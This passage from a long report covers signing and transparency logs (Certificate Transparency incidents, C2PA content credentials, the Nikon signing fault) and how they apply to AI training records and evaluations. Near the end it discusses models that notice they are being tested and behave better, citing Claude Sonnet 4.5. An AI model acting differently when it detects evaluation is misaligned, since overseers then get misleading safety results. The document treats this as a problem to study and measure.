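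In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several more years but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. Until now, most organisations had put encryption first, because spies can record secret messages today and decrypt them later, whereas signatures are safe until somebody can forge them. Valsorda still puts encryption first but argues that signatures have become urgent too.

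### Records that must last for decades

Old AI records will probably need to be re-signed, and an independent archive could do this. Suppose a developer signed a record of a training run in 2026 with P-256. In 2027 the archive could hash the record together with its old signature, add the date, and sign the result with ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards. Someone who learned to forge P-256 signatures in 2030 could backdate a false record, but couldn't produce the archive's signature from 2027. A court in 2036 could ask for both signatures.

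The archive has to be independent, because a developer that re-signed its own records could replace the embarrassing ones before signing. It also has to sign the records before anyone forges one. Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed exactly when they found the weaknesses, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether a government found them earlier. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA did, but has no evidence. The archive's signature would prove only that a record existed in 2027, not that it was genuine.

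Once somebody has broken a signature scheme, a developer accused of having lied in 2026 could also disown a genuine record by claiming that somebody else forged it. A dated signature from the archive would make that claim much less believable, so regulators have a reason to start re-signing records even if they think forgery is unlikely.

Old records can also be protected without relying on signatures. Since 1995 a company called Surety has used the classified advertisements of *The New York Times* to publish a hash that covers its customers' documents. To backdate a document, a forger would have to change old newspapers in libraries or find a flaw in the hash function. A regulator could likewise publish a hash of all the AI records it received each week.

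Developers could also sign each new record with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, another NIST standard whose security depends only on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. Together the two signatures take up at least about 11 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for P-256. That is a burden for a website that sends signatures to every visitor, but negligible beside a weights file of many gigabytes.

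The attack on HAWK shows that newer schemes can fail too, so we shouldn't expect this switch to be the last. Otto measures readiness by the ability to change algorithms more than by faith in any one of them. Hurst makes a similar point about military equipment, which may stay in use for decades and must be able to change algorithms without an outage. Software that signs training records can get a new algorithm in an update, but an AI chip with a signing key built in at the factory may not be able to. If it can't, a data centre that bought thousands of these chips would have to replace them or stop relying on their signatures.

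## How Certificate Transparency works and what it has caught

Google learned of DigiNotar's rogue certificate only after seven weeks, from a user in Iran. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that lets website owners find such certificates themselves. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) is an experimental internet specification, RFC 6962, written by three Google engineers. It proposed that certificate authorities (CAs) enter every certificate they issue in a log, and that browsers eventually refuse any certificate without proof of logging.

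### Submission and the signed promise

Before issuing a certificate, a CA writes a draft, called a precertificate, with the same contents plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The CA signs the draft and sends it to several logs. Under Laurie and colleagues' rules, a draft for the wrong customer counts as a wrongly issued certificate. Otherwise, a CA that was caught could claim it had never meant to issue the final certificate. Symantec, then a large CA, seems to have argued something like this in 2016 about a draft that used a banned hash function, though it later backed down, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*.

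The log's software checks that the draft's signature leads back to a CA on the log's list. This keeps out spam and shows whom to blame for a bad entry. The software doesn't check whether the website's owner asked for the certificate.

The log then immediately returns a signed timestamp, which is the operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, usually 24 hours. The CA puts the timestamps from several logs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the customer.

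When someone visits the website, the browser checks the timestamps with the logs' public keys, which it already has. It doesn't contact the logs, so the page opens without delay and the log operators don't learn who visited it. Because the timestamps arrive with the certificate, the browser can also reject a certificate that lacks valid ones. It couldn't be that strict when a check depended on the CAs' unreliable status servers.

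The merge delay makes this speed possible, but it also means a rogue certificate can be in use for up to a day before anyone can see it in the log. A day is a sixth of the lifetime of the shortest-lived certificates now available.

### An eight-entry tree by hand

A dishonest operator could break its promise or later delete an embarrassing entry. To let outsiders check for both, a log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure Meiklejohn and colleagues use to commit to a training dataset.

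Suppose a log holds eight certificates, with hashes H1 to H8. The log's software joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives H12, H34, H56 and H78. It repeats this to get H1234 and H5678, and once more to get the root, a single hash for the whole log. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time.

An inclusion proof shows that a certain certificate is in the log. For certificate 6, the operator supplies H5, H78 and H1234. The verifier, who has the certificate and the signed root, then does four calculations:

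1. Hash certificate 6 to get H6.
2. Hash H5 and H6 together to get H56.
3. Hash H56 and H78 together to get H5678.
4. Hash H1234 and H5678 together and compare the result with the root.

If the two match, certificate 6 is in the tree. To fake this proof, the operator would have to find different inputs that give the same root, and nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256, the hash function that logs use.

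A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the signed root when the log had six certificates. That root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The operator now supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The monitor recalculates the old root from the first two. It then hashes H56 with H78 to get H5678, and H1234 with H5678 to get the new root. Both roots were calculated from the same H1234 and H56, so the first six certificates have not changed. If the operator had replaced certificate 3 in the meantime, H1234 would have changed, and no three values could produce both roots.

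These proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. An inclusion proof needs three hashes for a log of eight entries, ten for 1,024, and 30 for 2^30, which is slightly more than a billion. Each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof for the largest of these logs takes 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. If each certificate took two kilobytes, a full copy of that log would fill about two terabytes.

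### Who reads the logs

A log can contain bad certificates. It will accept a rogue certificate from a hacked CA because the CA's signature is valid, and it may also accept expired or revoked certificates. According to Laurie and colleagues, a browser can conclude from a timestamp only that the website's owner has had some time to notice a problem and act. The owner may not have looked, or the CA may have refused to revoke the certificate.

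The system therefore depends on monitors. A monitor downloads every new entry, recalculates the root and compares it with the one the operator signed. It then searches the entries for the domain names it tracks. A large company can run its own monitor, and a smaller one can sign up for a service that emails it whenever a certificate appears for its domain. Anyone can search the entries for free on crt.sh, a website run by the CA Sectigo.

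### How browsers made logging compulsory

CAs had little reason to log their own mistakes until Google's Chrome browser began to require it. The requirement first applied in January 2015 to extended validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the customer's legal identity. Chrome removed the special status of any such certificate that lacked proof of logging. In October 2016 Google announced that it would extend the rule to all new certificates from public CAs. It later delayed the change to give other browser makers more time, as Sleevi (2017) explained in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*.

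The final rule covered certificates issued after 30 April 2018. O'Brien (2018), in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome*, told CAs that visitors to a website with an unlogged certificate would see a full-page warning. Enforcement began on 24 July 2018 with Chrome 68, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a US government guide. Websites could keep using older certificates until they expired.

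Apple introduced a similar rule in October 2018, but Chrome had so many users that its policy alone had made logging effectively compulsory, as Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* (2021) points out. Firefox did not require logging until February 2025, and its Android version did not until that November. Firefox users had already benefited for years, because CAs were logging certificates to satisfy Chrome.

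Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, Chrome rejects an unlogged certificate when somebody tries to use it, so nobody has to search for unlogged certificates. Issuing one does not count as misissuance. Google makes exceptions for companies that run their own internal CAs or manage their employees' browsers.

Compulsory logging also puts the names of internal servers and unannounced products on a permanent public list when certificates are issued for them. Some customers of DigiCert, a large US CA, had been opting out of logging for this reason. The certificate vendor Certera warned them in *Chrome Policy Update 2026* that the option would end on 1 June 2026.

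### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs and disclosed it four days later. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, traced it to Symantec's internal testing. The certificate was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think it had put any users at risk.

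After a warning from Google, Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates, affecting five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google's engineers then found several more in a few minutes, using only Certificate Transparency logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 that its first audit had missed, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

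According to Mozilla's summary, the practice began in April 2009, so it had gone on for more than six years. The draft for google.com was discovered within days because it was for an extended validation certificate, which Chrome already required CAs to log. Symantec didn't have to log its ordinary certificates until June 2016, when Google began requiring it to, almost two years before other CAs had to.

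In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla mailing list drew attention to more questionable certificates. Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates under its authority without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was deficient. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal. In April 2018 Chrome would reject certificates Symantec had issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 almost all the rest. Mozilla planned similar steps for Firefox. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

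Browser makers first stopped trusting the certificates Symantec had issued before logging became compulsory, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes as the most at risk. Logging gave them a better basis for deciding which certificates they could distrust later than they had had with DigiNotar. Still, they continued to trust some certificates from Symantec's old systems for three years after Google found the first improperly issued one, mostly because so many websites had to replace their certificates.

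### WoSign's false dates

From 1 January 2016, industry rules barred CAs from issuing certificates with SHA-1, a hash function that had become too weak. Browsers enforced this by looking at the issue date in each certificate. The CA writes that date itself, and as Ristic (2017) notes, nobody can check it without a public log.

WoSign, a Chinese CA, backdated some certificates it issued in January 2016 to December 2015. Three of them were dated 19 or 20 December but contained log timestamps from 4, 5 and 18 January. A CA has to put the timestamps in before it signs the certificate, so WoSign must have signed these three at least 16 to 29 days after the dates it wrote on them.

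Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* estimates that WoSign probably backdated 67 certificates. The evidence for most of them is circumstantial but persuasive. Mozilla examined 939 SHA-1 certificates made from one template and found that nearly all were dated on Chinese working days, but 62 were dated on a single ordinary Sunday, 20 December. WoSign replied that most of the disputed certificates were normal orders.

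The logs supplied the proof in this case, but they did not prompt the investigation. In June 2015, a man who controlled one small page on GitHub obtained certificates for all of github.com through a flaw in WoSign's checks. WoSign noticed and revoked them the next day, but it told no browser maker and left the flaw in place for two months. The investigation began only on 17 August 2016, after GitHub's security team contacted Google. By then, the false dates were about seven months old.

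Whalley (2016) reports in *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates* the conclusion that WoSign had knowingly broken the rules. WoSign had also bought another CA, StartCom, and tried to mislead browser makers about the purchase. Chrome rejected any certificate that either company issued after 21 October 2016. Older certificates could keep working for a time if the companies had logged them properly or they belonged to known customers. StartCom stopped issuing certificates at the start of 2018.

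WoSign had also passed regular audits that missed several of these faults. Its chief executive told Mozilla that one of the faults was too technical for most auditors to find. Mozilla later stopped accepting audits from the firm's Hong Kong auditor. Laws that rely on yearly audits of AI developers could also let faults go unnoticed, because an auditor sees what the company shows it, while anyone who suspects a problem can search a public log.

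### Fina's twelve certificates

Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the locations of websites. An impostor at that address could watch which sites people visit or send them to fake ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025 a Croatian CA, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission.

Fina entered all twelve certificates in public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs and sells a monitoring service, but it noticed nothing for more than 18 months. Cloudflare admitted three failures in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Its alerts didn't work for certificates issued for IP addresses. It had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review by hand, and it had no adequate filter. Its alerts also produced so many false alarms that it hadn't turned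 them on for every domain it owned.

Outsiders eventually found the certificates, and somebody posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then misfiled two reports sent to its own vulnerability reporting programme. It began to respond on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list. That day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates that were still valid. Fina had already revoked the other nine, several within minutes, and had then kept issuing new ones.

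Fina said that it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong address. It assured Cloudflare that the private keys had never left Fina's control, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Once people started looking, they soon found other faulty Fina certificates, including one for an address belonging to Oracle.

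Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's did. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare's warning, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most software that looks up websites doesn't require logging. That software would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them.

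| Case | First bad certificate | Time until outsiders noticed | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, google.com | September 2015 | 4 days at most | Compulsory logging from June 2016 |
| Symantec, other test certificates | April 2009 | More than 6 years | Browsers removed trust in 2018, after further failures |
| WoSign, false dates | January 2016 | About 7 months | Browsers rejected new certificates from October 2016, and later all |
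| Fina, 1.1.1.1 | February 2024 | More than 18 months | Microsoft blocked the certificates |

The delays in the table depend more on who was reading the logs than on the logs themselves. Google and Cloudflare both had the skill to spot a certificate in their own name, but only Google had a working alarm. The record can't show how many mis-issued certificates have gone unnoticed, or how many attacks never happened because a CA knew people would see the entry.

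### When a log fails

An operator working with an attacker could also show different versions of the log to different people. It could give the victim's browser a timestamp, and a valid proof if the browser asks for one, from a version of the tree that contains the rogue certificate, and show monitors a version without it. Each version is consistent with itself, so neither side sees anything wrong until they compare the signed roots. Two different roots for trees of the same size would prove the fraud, because the operator signed both.

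Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and monitors to exchange roots routinely, a practice they called gossip, and were confident that it would expose such an operator promptly. It never became common. A revised specification from 2021, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, concedes that split views can defeat the checks and that each log therefore has to count as a trusted third party. (The industry never adopted version 2.0, and most logs still follow the original design or a close relative.)

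The practical defence is to require more than one log. For Chrome, a certificate needs timestamps from at least two logs, or three if it lasts longer than 180 days, so an attacker needs more than one dishonest log operator as well as a bad CA. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes the software Google uses to check that logs are available, add certificates as promised and give consistent answers. An engineer on duty aims to respond to problems within a day. This monitoring makes the system safer but gives a lot of responsibility to one company, which also makes the leading browser and operates some of the logs.

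Attackers can gain access to a log's signing key even when its operator is honest. In May 2020 they used a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers, to reach the signing key of one of DigiCert's logs. DigiCert found no sign that they had used the key or even noticed it, but it closed the log to new entries. Anyone with the key could have signed timestamps for certificates that never appeared in the log. Browsers would still have required a timestamp from a second log, so the key alone would not have been enough to make them accept an unlogged certificate.

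A hardware fault can also end a log. In 2021 Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, found that the entries in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log no longer produced the root that DigiCert had signed. A single bit in one stored hash had flipped, perhaps because of a cosmic ray, and the error had changed every hash above it, including the root. DigiCert couldn't correct the entry without contradicting its signature, and it couldn't find a certificate that matched the wrong hash without breaking SHA-256, so it had to retire the log. Websites kept working because their certificates also had timestamps from other logs. A regulator that ran a single log of AI models would have no other log to rely on.

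The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 could be more serious, because they might affect every log at once. Under the 2013 design, operators sign with either RSA or P-256, the elliptic curve that Filippo Valsorda suspects is broken or badly weakened. If he is right, a forger could fake the signatures of a CA and two logs without hacking anyone, and browsers would accept a certificate that no monitor had seen. The Merkle tree relies only on SHA-256, so the forger still couldn't change entries that monitors have already copied.

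### Merkle Tree Certificates

Post-quantum signatures would fix this but are much larger. An ML-DSA signature takes at least 2.4 kilobytes, so a certificate with one signature from the CA and two from logs would need more than 7 kilobytes for signatures alone.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging the certificate with its log entry. The CA puts many certificates in one tree and signs the root, instead of signing each certificate separately. Each website sends an inclusion proof, which takes less than a kilobyte even for a tree of a billion certificates. If the browser has already received the root in a software update, it needs no signature. Connections that involve an out-of-date browser, or a certificate too new for its root to have reached browsers, still need the larger version with signatures.

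The proposal also makes logging part of issuing a certificate. At present a CA can issue a certificate without logging it, and some software would still accept it, including most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1. A Merkle Tree Certificate consists largely of the proof that it is in the log, so a CA can't make one without logging it. If an AI evaluator issued test reports in the same form, every valid report a cloud provider received would be in the public record.

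A smaller change came in March 2025, when Chrome agreed to accept logs that publish their trees as ordinary files. These logs are cheaper to run. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025), Matthew McPherrin explains that one such design, Sunlight, finishes adding an entry before it returns the timestamp. Its operator therefore can't return a timestamp and then fail to add the entry.

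### The conditions for success, applied to a training run

Laurie and colleagues remark that a log of this kind could hold any sort of data, given a rule for what counts as a valid entry. Certificates were an easy case because each is a short file in a standard format, and software can read which website it names and which CA signed it. A log of released models could be almost as uniform, with a hash, a developer's name and a date in each entry. Sigstore's log already works roughly this way.

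A training run has no standard form. It may last for months, stop and restart, or branch into dozens of experiments. If a rule required developers to log any run above 10^26 operations, a developer could describe its work as four runs of 3 × 10^25 each and log none of them. A regulator would first have to define what counts as one run. It might do better to ask for a daily record of what each group of chips was doing, which leaves less room for argument about where one run ends and the next begins.

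Certificate Transparency logs also had readers with a reason to check the entries and something to check them against. A certificate names the website it could harm, and the website's owner knows which certificates it ordered, so Google could easily tell that the draft for google.com was wrong. An AI developer could just as easily spot a forged entry in its own name. But if the developer lies about its data, the people harmed are authors, customers or perhaps a rival government. They see only a hash, and have no list of the developer's real training runs to check it against.

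Cloudflare missed Fina's certificates partly because it had too many genuine ones to review. A log of large training runs would be somewhat easier to monitor, because there are so few frontier developers that a few inspectors could read every entry. A government would have to pay the inspectors, and they would need evidence from outside the log to judge whether an entry was true.

Finally, a few browser makers could refuse unlogged certificates on behalf of billions of people, and Chrome's decision was enough to change the whole industry. This worked because a website certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, so one that a CA keeps out of the logs to avoid detection won't work against Chrome users. But a model trained in secret is still valuable to its developer, which can run it in its own data centre for research or trading without showing anyone a proof. A cloud provider or customer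 could refuse an unlogged model only if the developer tried to host it with them or sell it to them.

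## Content credentials and the gap between a valid signature and a true claim

A photograph is much easier to sign than a training run, because a single device creates it as one file in a fraction of a second and can sign it immediately. If a valid signature can ever show that a claim is true, it should be able to do so for a photograph.

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021 to write a standard for signed media. A file that follows the standard carries content credentials, which are signed data about its origin and edits. The format can hold positive attestations, such as a camera's signed statement that it took a picture, and negative labels, such as an image generator's signed statement that a model made the picture.

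C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes a field for the type of source, with separate codes for a picture made entirely by a model and a photograph retouched by one. According to C2PA, apps that read credentials should put a badge or icon on files that pass the checks. A picture from ChatGPT can get the same badge as one from a camera, so a hurried reader may mistake the badge on an AI-generated picture for proof that the picture is real.

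### The parts of a credential

A credential starts with assertions, which are separate statements about the file, such as the camera model or the location. The technical specification, C2PA (2026), requires one of them to contain a hash of the picture. This hash leaves out the part of the file that holds the credential, since a hash can't cover itself. The device then writes and signs a claim that lists the assertions with a hash of each.

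If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches its hash. If they replace the hash, the assertion that contains it no longer matches the claim. If they rewrite the claim, the signature fails, and they can't make a new one without the device's private key.

Software that checks a credential can rate it "well-formed", "valid" or "trusted". A credential is well-formed if it follows the rules of the format. It is valid if, in addition, the signature is correct and nobody has revoked the signer's certificate. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to a certificate authority (CA) on a list that the software accepts. This last requirement matters because anyone can set up a CA, issue a certificate in Nikon's name and use it to sign a picture, whose credential could then be valid but would not be trusted.

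### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera records its model, the time and its GPS position, adds a small preview and the hash, and signs the claim. The owner can change the camera's clock, so software can also send a hash to a time-stamping authority, an independent service that returns a signed time.

At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. The editing program adds a second credential, which names the camera's version as an ingredient and lists both edits. If the editor had used AI to remove a lamp post, the program would have added the code for AI and could have marked the changed area.

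A reader gets only the edited picture and can't recalculate the hash of the original, so the editing program checks the camera's credential when it opens the file and records the result. Readers then have to trust that record. If somebody had already cropped the picture with a tool that ignores credentials, the crop would be missing from the history, and C2PA treats the next signer as vouching for the crop. Since version 2.3, the specification has recommended that the signer also declare whether each list of edits is complete. This is useful, but readers have to trust the signer for it too.

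The newspaper removes the GPS position because a resident let the photographer shoot from a private balcony. The new claim records that the newspaper removed something. The newspaper signs the final version with its own certificate and posts it on a social network.

The network makes a smaller copy to save space. This changes the pixels, so the hash no longer matches, and the network may delete the credential. The reader then has no more evidence about the picture than about an unsigned one.

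C2PA's remedy is the durable credential. The signer hides a watermark containing an identifier in the picture and stores a copy of the credential online. If the credential is missing, software uses the identifier to find the stored copy, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes. Software can also search by fingerprint, a summary of the picture's appearance that survives resizing.

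Neither method is as exact as a hash. If a forger altered a face in the picture but left the watermark intact, the software would still retrieve the newspaper's credential. The reader would have to compare the picture with the stored preview to notice the change. Somebody also has to run the online credential store for as long as anyone might want to check the picture.

### The trust list and the conformance programme

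C2PA keeps one list of certificate authorities (CAs) that may issue certificates for signing media and another of time-stamping authorities. An interim list was used in the early years, but C2PA froze it on 1 January 2026, and the Content Authenticity Initiative confirms that no new certificates can be added. Verification software can also accept other CAs, so a group of newspapers could keep its own list.

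To get a certificate from a CA on the official list, the maker of a camera or app must put the product through a conformance programme. The maker signs a legal agreement and explains how the product creates and stores its keys and how it resists tampering. The programme then assigns the product a maximum assurance level of 1 or 2. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines this level as the degree of confidence that what a product signs reflects its intended behaviour. The CA writes a level into each certificate, so checking software can distinguish a well-protected camera from a weaker one.

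According to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), the programme's first phase let applicants assert for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. Some products now also have to produce live evidence from their hardware when they request a certificate. But even a perfect audit would cover only the device and its software, and could not establish that the street in the photograph had flooded.

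The signature schemes may also need replacing. Version 2.3 of the specification allows only schemes based on RSA or elliptic curves. The permitted curves include P-256, one of those that the undisclosed findings of December 2026 may affect. C2PA expects people to be able to check a time-stamped credential indefinitely. If someone learns to forge these signatures, those checks will no longer be reliable, and a forger could imitate the time-stamping authority as well as the camera. C2PA lists post-quantum signatures as future work.

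### Nikon's eight days

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. The service was mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. On 4 September Nikon confirmed a fault, according to a company email in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. The photographer Adam Horshack had shown that the camera would put a genuine signature on an image it had not authentically captured. A later demonstration produced an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture, signed by the camera.

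Nikon suspended the service and then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*). Honest photographers lost theirs too. The cameras made the signatures themselves and nobody had to log them in public, so Nikon presumably had no list of signed pictures to search for false ones. Browser makers had been in a similar position with DigiNotar and had also rejected all of its certificates.

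The suspension did not stop forgeries straight away. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that it only kept new users from installing certificates. A camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, and a forger had no reason to do that. Revocation didn't always work either, because some websites that verify pictures evidently weren't using the code in C2PA's free software that checks for revoked certificates. heise online's *Photo news* found that these sites still accepted the false images.

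Time stamps make revocation harder to get right. They let software confirm that a camera signed a picture while its certificate was still good, so old photographs remain checkable even if the certificate is later revoked. But if a revocation counts only from the day the company discovers a fault, false pictures with earlier time stamps continue to pass. If the company dates the revocation back to the day the fault first appeared, genuine pictures signed since then fail as well. For Nikon, backdating would have invalidated few genuine pictures, because the service was only days old. If a fault went unnoticed for five years, the company would have to either reject five years of genuine pictures or keep accepting the false ones.

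Nikon promised a fix and further updates, but it is not publicly known when photographers could sign pictures again, or whether they can. Nikon had offered newspapers a camera whose signature was supposed to settle arguments about a picture. For a while, that signature was worse than no signature, because it could make a fake more credible.

### What platforms do with credentials

Camera makers and AI companies are adopting credentials quickly. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach one to every photo from the built-in camera app, which Google says has reached assurance level 2. In May 2026, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that issues certificates, adds time stamps and checks a picture's history. It works with two professional cameras, the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. OpenAI and Google's Gemini put credentials in the images they generate.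 C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) counts more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates.

A company's membership in C2PA is a poor guide to whether it preserves other people's content credentials. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the big platforms, were already on C2PA's steering committee when the Washington Post tested eight social platforms in October 2025. Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that its credential identified it as AI-made, and posted it with the default settings. All eight platforms removed the credential. Only YouTube gave any hint that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to find it, according to the Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

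One clip is a small sample, and platforms have improved since. In tests by Indicator in March 2026 and by Rijsbosch and colleagues in September, they labelled a good share of AI posts. IPTC traces many of the remaining failures to mismatched formats. OpenAI and Google use different versions of the C2PA standard, and in March Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta's image generator used older metadata without a C2PA credential. Instagram, which Meta owns, checked for the older metadata and apparently ignored C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. These are engineering problems, and IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, said the platforms had the talent to fix them "tomorrow" if they made it a priority.

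However, the later tests counted labels, and a platform can read a credential, add its own label and then delete the credential. A reader who sees "AI-generated" under a picture then has to trust the platform's label. The tests also used only AI-made media. A photographer's signed proof is stored in the same part of the file, so a platform that deletes all the data there deletes the proof too.

TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026. That may help, but California's coming ban on knowingly stripping provenance data is probably the better incentive.

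### Genuine signatures on false scenes

Even if every platform kept every credential, a camera would still sign a photo of whatever was in front of it. An activist could pay actors to stage a beating, photograph it and publish the photo with a valid credential. Someone could also photograph a screen showing an AI-generated picture. The specification lets a camera include a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is. This could reveal that the camera was pointed at a flat screen, but not that a beating was staged.

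C2PA tells users that credentials don't show whether provenance data is true, and that a picture's history can't show whether the picture is accurate. This is a fair reply to critics who fault the standard for failing to detect lies. But a reader who sees a badge beside a news photograph probably doesn't know about the disclaimer, and may take the badge as a sign that the photograph is accurate.

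Credentials help with some common deceptions. A signed date would expose an old flood photograph presented as this morning's, and a forger who deleted the date would also lose the camera's signature. A credential can also show that a picture with a newspaper's logo came from that newspaper. In both cases, the signer was in a position to know whether the disputed claim was true.

Paquin (2025) compares credentials to a clothing label, which people can remove, leave out or fake. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young et al., 2026), a Microsoft study that Paquin also worked on, examined signed provenance, invisible watermarks and fingerprints. It found that no single method reliably separates AI-made media from authentic media, as Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) reported.

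The study also considers attacks that make real pictures look fake and fake ones look real without breaking any cryptography. Suppose a politician wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a secret meeting. An aide could open it in an AI editor and change a few leaves on a tree. The editor would correctly sign the new version as AI-modified, and platforms might put an AI label on it. Anyone who opened the full history could see how little had changed, but most people would see only the label.

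Young and her co-authors propose ways to reach high confidence in a picture's provenance. One is to better protect the keys and software inside cameras and phones with secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a chip. That would make another failure like Nikon's less likely, but the aide's trick would still work, because the AI editor worked correctly. Platforms could reduce the damage by showing which part of the picture had changed, which the format already allows.

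### Photographers who can't or won't sign

The World Privacy Forum, a research group, worries about what credentials could reveal. A signed photograph of police violence might contain the time, the place and a certificate that can be traced to the camera's owner. In its own study of possible harms, C2PA accepts that people could lose control of personal information and that governments could use the system to suppress speech.

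C2PA replies that credentials are optional, that the core standard doesn't require anyone's name, and that users can remove sensitive details. The World Privacy Forum points out that the companies building the products may not follow this guidance. For example, an app could include the location by default, or a platform could require a name.

Engineering can address part of the objection. A Pixel 10 uses each signing key only once, and its certificates don't identify the owner, so nobody should be able to link two photographs to each other or to a person (method described in Security Affairs' *Google Pixel 10 adds C2PA to camera and Photos*). Microsoft has released a prototype that hides the signer's identity while still letting others check the signature. But this privacy also means that investigators who find one false picture from such a phone can't easily find the others it has signed.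 After a fault like Nikon's, Google might have to distrust every phone of that model.

Durable credentials use an invisible watermark that points to a copy of the credential online, so a newspaper can still recover its proof if a platform carelessly strips the credential from a photo. Unless the app lets users switch off both the credential and the watermark, the same feature could expose a witness who deletes the credential for safety without realising that the watermark remains.

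Other photographers will not have a camera that can sign their pictures. Canon's two models cost about $4,300 and $6,300 at launch, and a freelance reporter in a war zone may own a ten-year-old camera. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials, and adds that it does not want a two-tier system in which people always trust unsigned pictures less.

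That answer helps the freelance reporter, but it also lets a forger leave the credential off. Cheap phones that sign every photo would ease the conflict over time. Until then, a newspaper can reasonably accept an unsigned picture from a reporter it knows and ask a stranger for more evidence.

### Signed test results for AI models

An AI evaluator's software, like a camera, can sign an accurate record of something misleading. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests on average, and a safety test contains 100 of them. The model's answers vary at random, so the score changes from run to run. A developer that runs the test 20 times has about a 70% chance of getting at least one run with 95 or more refusals. It can publish the signed report of its best run and discard the other 19. The model's hash, the questions and the score in that report would all be correct.

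C2PA's declaration that a list of edits is complete suggests a remedy. The report could state how many times the developer had run the test. It would be better for the testing software to number the runs, so that a customer who received report 14 would know to ask about the first 13. The developer could still run practice tests with different software, but it would have to guess how the official run would turn out.

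Signed evaluation results can mislead in the same way as a signed photo of a staged scene, because some models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it suspected a test. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, the evaluator signs an accurate record of unusually good behavior. Stronger keys would not fix this. The evaluator would need a different measurement, such as a check of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

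Horshack found the fault in Nikon's camera within about a week of the launch because anyone could buy the camera and try to fool it. Very few outsiders can experiment with the testing systems inside an AI company, so a similar fault there could last for years. Before accepting signed results from such a system, a regulator could require the developer to let independent researchers attack a copy and to pay them for any faults they find.

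## Whether a training run or a deployment can be attested today

A signed test report covers one set of weights. A regulator who accepts it may also want to know how the developer trained those weights, and whether the developer is now using the same weights to serve customers. Developers can already produce fairly good evidence about which weights generated an answer. Evidence about training is much weaker, and nobody has yet produced it for a whole frontier training run.

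### Replaying saved steps

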